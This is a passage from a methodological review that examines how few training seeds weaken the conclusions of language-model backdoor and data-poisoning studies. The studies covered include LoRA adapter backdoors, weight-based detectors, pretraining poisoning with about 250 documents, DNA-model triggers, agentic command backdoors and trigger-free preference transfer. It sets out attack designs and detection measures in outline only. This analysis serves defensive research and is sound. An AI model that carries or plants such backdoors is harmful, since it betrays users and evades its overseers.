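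Lelle divides the table into a "leakage" region (15 to 17 examples), a high-variance region (18 to 22) and the start of saturation (23 and 24). The boundaries are doubtful, because a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If the corrected value is 26.6 points, the true value could easily be 14. Lelle gives the standard deviations in the high-variance region as 14 to 22 points, but at 19 examples the standard deviation is 5.5, lower than any in the leakage region. The small spread at 23 and 24 is more believable, partly because ASRs close to 100% have little room to differ.

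### Did the choice of examples cause the spread?

Each of Lelle's seeds set the choice of poisoned examples, the adapter's initial values and the order of the data, so any of the three could have caused the spread, alone or together. Lelle's explanation is that some random draws of 22 poisoned examples make an effective backdoor and others do not. If so, an attacker would gain by choosing the examples carefully.

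The explanation is plausible because some poisoned examples are more effective than others. In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 gave an ASR of 92.3% with deliberately selected images and 87.1% with random ones. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that selection achieved the same effect with about 25% to 53% fewer poisoned images when the attacker knew the victim's set-up. However, both papers compare an optimised selection with a random one, while Lelle's explanation requires large differences between random selections.

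Adapters also vary between seeds when there are no poisoned examples. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the similar task of classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Its 15 seeds set the initial values and the batch order. The two methods' standard deviations differed by a factor of five, and LoRA had a few especially poor runs. With learning rates selected for the task, every LoRA run came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning's median, so the spread also depended on the training settings.

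In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, the retrained adapters all used the same fixed lists of examples, so the seed affected only things like initial values, example order and dropout. Even so, going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples slightly lowered the error with two of the three new seeds and raised it with the third.

One of Lelle's own experiments is weak evidence against the explanation. With 25 poisoned examples and the rank reduced from 16 to 8, the three adapters had ASRs between 51.7% and 55.0%, a difference of two injections out of 60. Each seed had drawn its own 25 examples, and the choice of examples should matter most when an attack is only half effective, as this one was. However, three runs may agree by luck, and an adapter of lower rank may respond differently.

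### A crossed design

Finding the cause would require training adapters with different combinations of examples, initial values and data orders. A crossed design includes every possible combination of the chosen versions of these factors.

Each of Lelle's seeds fixed both the set of poisoned examples and the combination of initial values and data order. In a grid with the three sets as rows and the three combinations as columns, the three runs at one count therefore fill only the diagonal. The ASR would be the same across each row if only the examples mattered, and the same down each column if only the initial values and data order mattered. Diagonal ASRs of, say, 90%, 80% and 40% could occur in either case, so an experimenter needs the other six cells to tell the two cases apart.

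Separating all three factors takes a three-dimensional grid. Four example sets, four sets of initial values and four orders require 64 adapters, which is fewer than Lelle trained for the whole study. The ASR of each adapter is then

ASR = overall mean + example effect + initialization effect + order effect + interactions + noise

An interaction is an effect of a particular combination, such as a set of examples that works only if it comes late in training. Averaging the 16 adapters that share an example set cancels the separate effects of initialization and order, because every set meets the same four of each. The variance between the four averages is therefore

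example variance + (example–initialization variance)/4 + (example–order variance)/4 + (remaining variance)/16

The variances of the other two factors come from corresponding averages, and the remaining differences in the grid give the interactions. Four versions of each factor would give only rough estimates, but they could show whether the choice of examples accounts for most of the spread or hardly any.

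Keeping the order constant while the examples change takes some care, because the choice of data affects its order, as *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) points out. Here, every set has 22 examples and the 546 ordinary ones never change, so the experimenter can simply reserve 22 places in each shuffled sequence and fill them with whichever set is being used. Training some of the 64 adapters twice with identical settings would measure the noise from the hardware.

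Varying one factor at a time takes less compute. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on several datasets with the same optimizer seed and, separately, on one dataset with several optimizer seeds, and notes that the two kinds of repetition have different scientific interpretations. Lelle's question would need about 16 adapters, eight that differ only in their example set and eight that differ only in their training seed. This plan can't detect interactions between the factors. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) found that earlier studies had attributed variation in results to the wrong sources of randomness because they disregarded interactions.

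### A larger model

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, which has about seven billion weights, with the same task, trigger and training settings. The table gives the ASRs of the three adapters at each count, as percentages in ascending order. Each middle value is calculated from the published mean and range.

| Poison count | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
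| 5 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 25.6 |
| 7 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 78.3 | 66.1 |
| 10 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 98.3 | 85.0 |
| 15 | 91.7 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 96.1 |

Lelle's list of contributions gives the result for five examples as 58% attack success. That was the best of the three runs, and the mean was less than half as high. Someone who had trained only the worst adapter would have reported 3.3% and concluded that five examples do nothing. (The standard deviations printed for this model are no help, since four of the five match neither formula.)

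The transition zone on the 7B model clearly lies at lower counts of poisoned examples than on the 1.5B model. With 15 poisoned examples, the lowest ASR on the 7B model was 91.7%, while the mean on the 1.5B model was 31.1%. This gap is far larger than the variation between seeds, and it supports Lelle's conclusion that the larger of these two models needs fewer poisoned examples. With only one model of each size, the comparison doesn't establish a general rule about size.

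### Another model family, a lower rank and a second trigger

Lelle trained three poisoned adapters on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, each with 25 poisoned examples, so differences in poison count can't explain the results. One adapter reached an ASR of only 30%, while the other two reached 97% and 90%. A second published evaluation of the same adapters gave lower figures of 27%, 88% and 72%. Lelle attributes the discrepancies to one to three test inputs, but the drop from 90% to 72% amounts to 11 of the 60 inputs.

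That makes Lelle's description of two of the adapters as saturated rather generous. The mean over the three seeds was 70.6%, and the printed standard deviation of 31.2 points corresponds to a 95% interval of ± 95 points. The attack evidently can work on this model, since clean adapters had a mean ASR of 1.1%. Three runs at a single count are not enough to tell how often it works or how many examples it would need to work reliably, and Lelle makes no claim about where the middle of Llama's transition zone lies.

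Two further comparisons rely on the 100% that the original 1.5B adapter reached with 25 examples. Lelle later presents this as the result of three seeds, but only one rank-16 adapter used that trigger with 25 examples. The conclusion that a lower rank weakens the backdoor doesn't depend on that result. Three rank-32 adapters all reached 100%, compared with about 53% for the three rank-8 adapters, and the two groups had almost the same clean accuracy.

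Lelle infers that the second trigger, a longer phrase of mostly common English words, works less well than the first, but this conclusion is less secure. The second trigger's mean ASR was 79.4% with 25 examples. The first trigger's was 93.9% with 24, the nearest count at which it had three runs. The difference of 14.5 points has a standard error of about 8, which is too large for a firm conclusion from three runs each.

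### How the seed confounds a backdoor detector

Lelle also tested whether a user could detect a poisoned adapter from its weights alone. For each of the 196 matrices BA, Lelle calculated a size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. The detection score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. On the 1.5B model, poisoned adapters tended to score higher than clean ones, presumably because learning the backdoor changed some matrices more than others.

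The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of poisoned adapters that the detector catches against the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

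On the 1.5B model, Lelle compared four clean adapters with the 30 poisoned ones from the main table. The poisoned adapter scored higher in all 120 clean–poisoned pairs, so the AUC was 1.000. On the 7B model, with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the poisoned adapter scored higher in only 49 of 76 pairs, an AUC of 0.645.

The seed was the main reason. In units of 0.00001, the 7B adapters with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00, whether they were clean or trained on up to 15 poisoned examples. Those with seed 2 scored between 6.14 and 6.38, and those with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42. A poisoned adapter with seed 1 therefore looked cleaner than a clean adapter with seed 2. Poisoning raised the average score by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by about a quarter of it on the 7B model.

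Lelle attributes the differences between seeds to initialization. That is probably part of the cause, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that language models can retain fingerprints of their training seed. But the seed also set the order of the data, which may also have contributed. A researcher could still look for an effect of the poison by comparing each poisoned adapter with a clean one trained under the same seed, but someone who downloads an adapter doesn't have that clean version.

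On Llama 3.2 1B the same score failed again, with an AUC of 0.556, but four others out of the 19 that Lelle had tried on the first model separated the clean adapters from the poisoned ones perfectly. There were only three of each. A useless score is equally likely to produce any of the 20 possible orderings of clean and poisoned adapters, and two of these separate the groups completely, so it has a 10% chance of appearing perfect in one direction or the other. With 19 scores to choose from, a perfect AUC is weak evidence, as Lelle partly acknowledges by calling the cohort small.

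### Thresholds from four clean adapters

A detector needs a threshold above which an adapter counts as suspicious. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean 1.5B adapters, and so reports no false alarms. But if a fifth clean adapter came from the same process, each of the five would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding the threshold. The actual false-alarm rate could be much lower, or as high as about 50%, and the four observed scores would still be unsurprising.

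The margin was also narrow. In units of 0.00001, the clean adapters scored from 10.24 to 10.52, and the lowest-scoring poisoned adapter scored 10.62. The gap of 0.10 is about a third of the clean adapters' range, although Lelle describes it as roughly ten times their spread.

Lelle used the same four adapters to set the thresholds for the second detector, which does run the model. The detector puts various phrases in front of the test injections and subtracts the average ASR from the highest, on the theory that a backdoored adapter will react unusually strongly to some of them. The threshold for this difference was 2.5 percentage points. A clean adapter that Lelle trained later, for the experiment with the longer trigger, scored 3.1 with a set of phrases more than twice as large, so it would have been a false alarm under the original threshold.

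The seed also affected how many backdoors this detector caught. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it missed five of the 30 poisoned adapters. All five were trained on between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, and four of them used seed 2. In an earlier test that used only seed 42, the detector caught all four adapters trained on at least 15 poisoned examples.

Detection from weights may work better with more clean adapters and more features. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calibrated a 20-feature detector for each of three models with two to three billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. On 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters with seeds not used in calibration, it made no mistakes for any of the models. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could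 still be up to about 6%, but that is a much stronger result than one based on four. The overall size of the weight change, used alone, had an average AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61. They did not test a 7B model, so it is unknown whether their detector would work despite the seed effects that Lelle found there.

Varying only the seed is not enough to make a set of clean adapters representative. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32 and missed all three poisoned ones of rank 8. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a similar problem with fully fine-tuned models, where a detector flagged two of six clean models whose training recipe differed from that of the reference models. After Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

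## Pretraining: 72 models with three seeds per setup

Lelle could train dozens of adapters because each one is small. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of making a language model, starts from random weights and adjusts all of them on billions of words, mostly from the web. Each extra seed therefore requires another full training run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained 72 models from scratch, three for each setup, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic says the team used three seeds because training runs are inherently noisy.

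### Eight combinations of model size and data

Souly and colleagues investigated whether an attacker has to control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of documents. Earlier researchers had assumed a share, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more data, so for the largest models an attacker would have to control an unrealistic amount of text. A common guideline, Chinchilla-optimal, recommends training on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight.

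Following this guideline, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 12, 40, 140 and 260 billion tokens, respectively. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the recommended amount, for a total of eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they used three poison counts (100, 250 and 500 documents) and scattered the poisoned documents at random through the data. Three seeds for each of these 24 configurations gave 72 models.

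A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the recommended data for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. The documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack was successful if the trained model also produced gibberish after the trigger. Researchers can measure this behaviour directly on a pretrained model, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only become measurable after further training. (The section on checkpoint monitoring covers the experiments in which Souly and colleagues resumed training from existing checkpoints, continued it on clean data or changed the data order.)

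### Perplexity and the threshold of 50

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the text has T tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability of pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

If the model assigns every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if it assigns 1/500, the perplexity is 500. Gibberish has a high perplexity because it is hard to predict.

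Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded at that level. In Anthropic's plots, continuations without the trigger had a perplexity of about 25 to 50 for the 600M model and below 30 for the 7B and 13B models.

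An ASR measures the share of outputs on which the attack succeeds, while the average increase in perplexity also depends on how much each output changed. The average could reach 50 because all 300 outputs rose by about 50, or because one in ten rose by 500 and the rest stayed the same. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had tested a similar attack with a measure closer to ASR. It used a separate language model to calculate the perplexity of each output and reported the share above 100. For the 72 models, a run success probability has to be defined by a perplexity threshold instead of an ASR threshold.

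### 100, 250 and 500 documents

Souly and colleagues report that all models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents were backdoored, with perplexity increases above 200 at the end of training. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents. The attacks with 250 and 500 documents would have counted as successes at any threshold for the perplexity increase from 50 to 200.

The size of the effect varied. With 250 documents and the recommended amount of data, Anthropic's plot shows a final increase of about 240 for the 600M model and between 400 and 500 for the 7B and 13B models. So attack success at 250 documents was constant across model sizes only in the sense that every size passed the threshold. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

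There is still strong evidence that an attack doesn't need a fixed share of the training data. The 13B model trained on nearly 22 times the amount of data recommended for the 600M model. If the required share were fixed, and 100 documents were too few for the 600M model with that recommended amount, the 13B model would have needed more than 2,100. Yet 250 were enough in all three of its runs. Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

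It is harder to tell whether the required number is nearly the same for every model size. The experiments tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so if one model needed 110 and another 240, their final results would look identical. The training curves suggest that the number varied somewhat and that larger models, if anything, needed fewer documents. Perplexity began to rise after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600M model, and after about 100 to 125 in the 7B and 13B models.

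### What three successes out of three support

Suppose a set-up has a run success probability of p. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them succeed is pⁿ. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the smallest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For three runs, this gives 0.37. An attack that works in half of all runs would succeed in all three runs of one experiment in eight, and an attack that works in 80% of runs would do so about half the time. Three successes make it unlikely that the attack usually fails, but they can't establish that it is reliable.

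The table gives the bound for larger groups of runs with 250 documents, assuming all runs in a group have the same probability.

| Runs that all succeeded | Number of runs | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One set-up | 3 | 0.37 |
| The 2B model with all three amounts of data | 9 | 0.72 |
| All four model sizes with the recommended amount of data | 12 | 0.78 |
| All eight set-ups | 24 | 0.88 |

The last row is based on reading the statement that all models were backdoored as a claim about every run, not just the average for each setup. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* supports this reading, since it reports that 250 documents were enough to backdoor every model tested.

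The bound uses only whether each run passed the threshold, not by how much. If the results of different seeds cluster around one typical value, an increase of several hundred makes a failure much less likely than the bound allows. But if a backdoor sometimes fails to form at all, as in Carlini and Terzis's 5-million-parameter models, even very clear successes give little information about how often it fails.

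### Whether the eight set-ups can be pooled

It is reasonable to argue for pooling the set-ups because they had the same attack, trigger and number of poisoned documents, and the study's main finding is that model size and clean data made little difference. But this argument is partly circular, because three runs per set-up can't show that the probabilities are equal. The 600M model is also a reason for doubt, because if one of the four sizes was close to failing, it was probably this one. With 250 poisoned documents and the recommended amount of data, its perplexity began to rise only about three quarters of the way through training and ended well below that of the other sizes.

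The pooled figure is still useful if the success probability differs between set-ups. The chance of 24 successes is then the product of the eight probabilities, each cubed. This equals G²⁴, where G is their geometric mean (the eighth root of their product). G must therefore be at least 0.88. The ordinary mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the 24 successes support the claim that the attack works in at least 88% of runs, averaged over these eight set-ups.

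A single set-up could still have a much lower success rate than the average. If seven set-ups always succeeded and the eighth succeeded with probability 0.37, all 24 runs would succeed 5% of the time. A reader who doesn't want to assume that the 13B model behaves like the smaller ones has only its three runs as evidence.

Another assumption is that the runs are independent. According to Souly and colleagues, models at the same stage of training had seen the same poison samples. If the runs did share their poisoned documents, the repeats show how the attack varies with the randomness of training, but not with the choice of documents. With 250 random documents in each set, the difference between sets may well be small. The choice of trigger could matter more, but all 72 models had the same one.

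### What three failures leave possible

The same calculation also applies to the failures with 100 documents. All three runs fail with probability (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% for any p up to 0.63. An attack that works in half of all runs could therefore have looked like a complete failure in any one set-up. If all 24 runs failed, the average run success probability over the eight set-ups is at most 0.12 by the same 5% threshold. Anthropic is suitably cautious in describing 100 documents as not enough to "robustly backdoor any model".

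The training curves also suggest that 100 poisoned documents may be close to the transition zone for the larger models, whose perplexity began to climb after about that many in the runs with more poison. The comparison is imperfect because a model trained with 250 poisoned documents encounters the first 100 in roughly the first 40% of training, while a total of 100 is spread over the whole run. The study included no models trained from scratch with 125, 150 or 200 poisoned documents, the counts at which results would be most likely to differ between seeds.

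### Reading the shaded bands

Souly and colleagues plotted the average of the three seeds as a line and shaded the area between the lowest and the highest run. The shaded band shows all the observed variation but is easy to mistake for a confidence interval. A fourth run would be equally likely to rank first, second, third or last, so it has a 50% chance of falling outside the band and a 25% chance of falling below it. Adding seeds never narrows the band, but it usually narrows a confidence interval for the mean.

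The overlap between bands is also weak evidence that two model sizes behave alike. With 500 poisoned documents, the bands of all set-ups overlapped during training, which Souly and colleagues take as a sign that backdoors become effective after a fixed number of poisoned documents. But if results were normally distributed and two sizes differed by a full standard deviation, the ranges of three runs each would still overlap about 70% of the time. The close agreement between the average curves is better evidence.

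Souly and colleagues add that the relationship between poisoned documents seen and attack success became more consistent as models grew. Anthropic describes this as the curves for 250 and 500 documents matching more closely in the larger models. This pattern does not establish that larger models vary less between seeds, because three runs give too imprecise an estimate of the standard deviation. The 7B and 13B models were also each trained on only one amount of data, so they had fewer curves that could disagree.

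### An earlier study with one run per condition

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens. They tested four attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and also tested the gibberish attack at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. After pretraining, they trained each model further to behave as a chatbot and checked whether the attack still worked.

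They report no repeats with other seeds, and their plans for releasing the models imply that there were none. They list 105 checkpoints from seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training, which leaves one pretraining run for each of the 35 combinations of setting and size. Their computing budget is consistent with this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so 35 runs need about 61 × 10²¹ operations. At the 35% hardware efficiency they report, the runs would occupy hardware capable of 175 × 10²¹ operations, which is the total they give for all experiments.

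Their largest effects are convincing even with few repeats. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poisoned chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and results at 0.01% were similar across all five model sizes. The sizes act as partial repeats, as in the pooled calculation above. If all five models at one poisoning rate count as successes, the lower bound on the average probability that a run succeeds is 0.05^(1/5), or 0.55.

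Comparisons between individual models are much weaker. For most attacks, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size, and they suggest that the models may not have trained for long enough. Chance differences between runs could also have produced these irregular results. One attack was meant to make models favor certain products or false claims, and they measured its effect by comparing each poisoned model with an unpoisoned one of the same size. With only one model on each side, part of a small difference could be due to the seeds.

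The design also can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the number of poisoned tokens, the two explanations that interested Souly and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% always meant about a million poisoned tokens, whatever the model's size.

### One seed for clean and poisoned DNA models

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, used the seed as a control. They studied a 100-million-weight version of Evo 2 and an 800-million-weight model from the GENERator family, both of which continue a DNA sequence the way a language model continues a sentence. For each, they compared a clean model with three poisoned ones. Each poisoned model had a different short DNA sequence as its trigger, and the attack succeeded if the model followed the trigger with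 a fixed sequence, such as a long string of the letter A.

All Evo 2 models used model seed 1234, and all GENERator models used 1337. A poisoned model therefore started with the same weights as its clean counterpart and received the same data at every step, except where a poisoned stretch of DNA replaced a clean one. Koilakos and colleagues conclude that any difference in behaviour must come from the replacement.

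For the run in question this is sound, apart from any rounding noise in the hardware. Let A(s) be the ASR with poison under seed s, and B(s) the rate at which the clean model produces the same output. The experiment measures A(s) − B(s) for one value of s. The mean of this difference over many seeds is the poison's average effect, and the variance is the effect's between-run variation. One seed gives no estimate of the variance, because the sample formula divides by n − 1, which is zero.

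Sharing a seed can make a comparison more precise when experimenters use several seeds, because

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If some seeds are good for both models and others are bad for both, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. For an attack like this one, the reduction is almost zero, because a clean model has practically no chance of producing a fixed sequence of a thousand letters. B is therefore zero under every seed, and the difference varies exactly as much as A does.

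Sharing could help more with small changes in ordinary performance, which both models have in common. The benefit may still be modest. Summers and Dinneen found that training amplifies even a one-bit change to the weights, and replacing training data is a much larger disturbance. Replacing the same stretches with other harmless DNA would also change the model, so a third model trained that way would help distinguish the effect of the poison from the effect of any replacement.

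The study's statistical tests cover variation across prompts, not seeds. Koilakos and colleagues compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on 50 prompts that ended in the trigger, and they report a p-value of 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ for five of the six poisoned models. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.) This is 2/2⁵⁰, the smallest value the test can give with 50 prompts, so the perplexity must have moved in the same direction on every prompt. It is overwhelming evidence that the two networks in each of these comparisons differ, but it doesn't show how a model trained with seed 1235 would behave.

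The exception was a GENERator model whose trigger contained the TATA box, a common genetic signal. Its backdoor never worked beyond the level of noise, even when poisoned sequences made up 2% of the training data. GENERator reads DNA in blocks of six letters, and Koilakos and colleagues attribute the failure to the trigger's last block, ATATAT, which is the third most common in the training data. Its ordinary occurrences numbered about 31 million, compared with roughly 27,000 poisoned examples. Evo 2, which reads one letter at a time, did learn a backdoor with a similar trigger.

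Measurements on the trained model fit this account. After the trigger, the probability of the first block of the attacker's sequence was typically 0.0021, barely above the clean model's 0.0014, whereas one of the successful triggers raised it to 0.999. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one failed run. By the calculation used for the 100-document models, a single failure is compatible with a probability of success of up to 0.95 per run. Training the same model with a few more seeds would test the explanation directly. The only experiment that Koilakos and colleagues repeated with ten seeds needed much less compute. In it, they flipped labels in the training data of a simple classifier.

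### Three seeds for some conditions and one for others

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they trained three seeds for each combination of model size, two types of trigger and two types of poisoned document, for a total of 36 models. They ran each setup with a lower poisoning rate or no poisoning only once.

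A single clean model of each size is enough to show that the command comes from the poison, because the clean models never produced it. It is less useful for comparing ordinary ability. On a test of shell commands, the poisoned 4B models of one type chose the right first word 67.2% of the time, and the clean model did so 64.6% of the time. Without other clean runs, there is no way to tell whether this 2.6-point gap is unusual.

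With the more effective type of document and trigger, the success rate at 0.1% rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Hu and colleagues drew 32 outputs for each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command, so these figures are not ASRs in the usual sense. If each output independently had an 8% chance of containing the command, the success rate would be 93%. In plots that combine several triggers or document types, the shaded bands include variation between those as well as between seeds.

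Hu and colleagues also report that the attack still worked occasionally on the largest model at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. One run is enough to establish that this can happen, but estimating how often it would happen takes more runs. An attack that barely works is more likely to depend on the seed than one that succeeds on almost every prompt.

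## Fine-tuning studies with few repeats per condition

Fine-tuning a model costs far less than pretraining one, but researchers comparing many models, targets and defences may still be unable to afford repeat runs. Three groups handled this differently in 2026. One trained a single model in each of many conditions, another used two seeds per condition, and the third ran three trials in each of fewer conditions.

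### One run for each combination

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied an attack that needs no trigger. They told a language model, the teacher, to love an entity and to answer general questions as briefly as possible. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the entity and fine-tuned other models, the students, on the rest. The students still came to favour the entity. To measure the ASR, they asked each student 50 variants of a question such as "name your favourite country" and counted the answers that named the entity.

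They trained one model for each of the 32 combinations of two teachers, four students and four entities (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom). They trained another 32 models as controls, using answers from teachers that had not been instructed to love anything. They call repeating every condition five times "prohibitive" because the experiments had already cost several thousand dollars. Instead, they pooled the runs and reported a mean ASR of 51% with a variance of 0.08 for the attack, and a mean of 0.25% for the controls.

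On these figures, the standard error of the attack's mean is √(0.08/32), or 5 points, so the gap is ten standard errors. But the printed mean and variance match only the 16 runs on data from one teacher, Gemma-3. Over all 32 runs, the published tables give a mean of 44% and a variance of 0.10, so the gap is still about eight standard errors. The poisoned student named the target more often than its control in 30 of the 32 combinations and tied in the other two, and the clean models named it three times in about 1,600 answers. The attack clearly works on average across these models and entities.

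### What the pooled variance contains

With one run per combination of entity and student, the variance of 0.08 includes differences between entities, between students and between particular pairings of the two, as well as between-run variation and sampling error. It could be just as large if the seed had no effect, so it doesn't measure how much the seed matters. On the data from Gemma-3, the mean ASR over the four students was 82% for Reagan and 25% for Stalin. Differences between entities account for two thirds of the variance in those 16 runs, and the other sources together account for the remaining third.

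Each combination has only a single number. The attack in favour of Stalin had an ASR of 2% on OLMo-2, an open model with 13 billion weights, and the pooled figures don't show whether another seed would have given 2% or 40%. Draganov and colleagues could have found out with fairly little compute. Fine-tuning an open model took them about an hour on one graphics processor, so five runs of one combination with a filter and five without would have taken about ten hours, compared with the several hundred they used in total.

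Pooling can also support comparisons if there are enough conditions. In another experiment, they poisoned Gemma 3 models of three sizes in favour of 30 public figures, with one run for each figure and size. ASR rose by an average of 7 points in the 4-billion-weight model and 14 points in the 27-billion-weight model. The rise was greater in the larger model for 20 figures and smaller for four, and the mean difference is nearly three times its standard error. The results for single figures are much harder to interpret. From the smallest model to the largest, ASR rose by 0, 20 and 54 points for Neil Armstrong and by 58, 38 and 46 points for Marie Curie.

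They also report that the attack depends on the percentage of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples, contrary to what Souly and colleagues found in pretraining. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. They tested this with one student model and one entity, so pooling reduces the effect of chance much less here.

### Did the best filter help?

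Draganov and colleagues trained another 96 models to test six defences, with 16 runs each, all on data from Gemma-3. One of the six was a baseline that simply removed 10% of the examples at random. It left a mean ASR of 55.7%, with a variance of 0.043. The most effective filter was a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked and which entity it promoted. It left a mean ASR of 47.7%, with a variance of 0.049. (Paraphrasing every answer worked better than any filter.)

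The filter's apparent benefit is 8.0 points. If the two sets of runs are treated as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.043/16 + 0.049/16) = 0.076, or 7.6 points

The difference is about one standard error, and its 95% interval is roughly −7 to 23 points. On this calculation, the filter might strengthen the attack slightly or weaken it by as much as two fifths. The pooled means are therefore too imprecise to establish or rule out a small benefit.

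### Matching runs by model and entity

Most of that uncertainty comes from differences between entities, which affect both sets of runs alike. Reagan had a high ASR with and without the filter, and Stalin usually had a low one. Each filtered run has an unfiltered counterpart with the same student and entity, so one can subtract the two ASRs and analyze the 16 differences.

The ASR was lower with the filter in 14 of the 16 pairs. The mean difference is still 8.0 points, but the differences have a standard deviation of only 7.8 points, so the standard error is 7.8/√16, or 2.0 points. Pairing reduces the standard error because the two sets of ASRs rise and fall together (their correlation is 0.94). Using the same seed for two models helps in the same way when the seed affects both similarly. The 95% interval is now 4 to 12 points, so the filter seems to help a little.

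However, that conclusion depends on the baseline. Draganov and colleagues also trained the same 16 combinations with no defence. Since every example in these datasets was poisoned, removing a random tenth should hardly matter, so the two sets of runs are nearly repeats of each other. Yet the mean ASR without any defence was 50.7%, 5 points lower than after the random removal. The table compares both baselines with the filter and with paraphrasing, in percentage points. The calculations use the ASRs of the single runs and the sample variance formula, which raises the 7.6 points above to 7.8.

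| Comparison | Fall in mean ASR | Standard error, unmatched | Standard error, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random removal to the filter | 8.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| From no defence to the filter | 3.0 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| From random removal to paraphrasing | 19.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| From no defence to paraphrasing | 14.8 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| From no defence to random removal | −5.0 | 8.9 | 3.3 |

Even after matching, the filter's benefit over the undefended runs is only one standard error. Paraphrasing lowers the ASR by about a third against either baseline, more than the "marginal" reduction Draganov and colleagues describe. This doesn't undermine their main conclusion that none of these defences brings the ASR down to the level of clean data, because the mean ASR after paraphrasing was still 36%.

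The disagreement between the baselines comes mostly from OLMo-2. Its ASR was more than 20 points higher after random removal for three of the four entities, and for Stalin it was 35% instead of 2%. In the other three students, the two sets of runs typically differed by 9 points, about what sampling error alone would produce with 50 answers per run. Either OLMo-2 varies a lot from run to run, or something besides the seed and the missing tenth changed between its two sets of runs. For Stalin on OLMo-2, the filter left an ASR of 12%, which is much lower than the 35% baseline but higher than the 2% one.

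Matching also doesn't make the 16 pairs independent. The four students for an entity presumably trained on the same filtered dataset, so if the filter did well on that dataset by luck, all four would benefit. With the four entities as the units of analysis instead of the 16 pairs, the interval in the first comparison is slightly wider, from 3 to 13 points.

### Two seeds and nine settings

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) developed a method to audit fine-tuned models for attacks in which a type of task serves as the trigger. For example, a poisoned model might insert a certain singer's name whenever a user asks for a short verse. They counted an attack as successful if the chosen content appeared in at least 60% of 90 responses to the task.

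They trained most of their models with a single seed, but used two seeds in one experiment. In that experiment, they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in nine settings, each pairing one of three tasks with one of three forms of inserted content. For each setting they tried two poison counts, 50 and 100, and two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. With two seeds for each combination, this came to 72 poisoned models.

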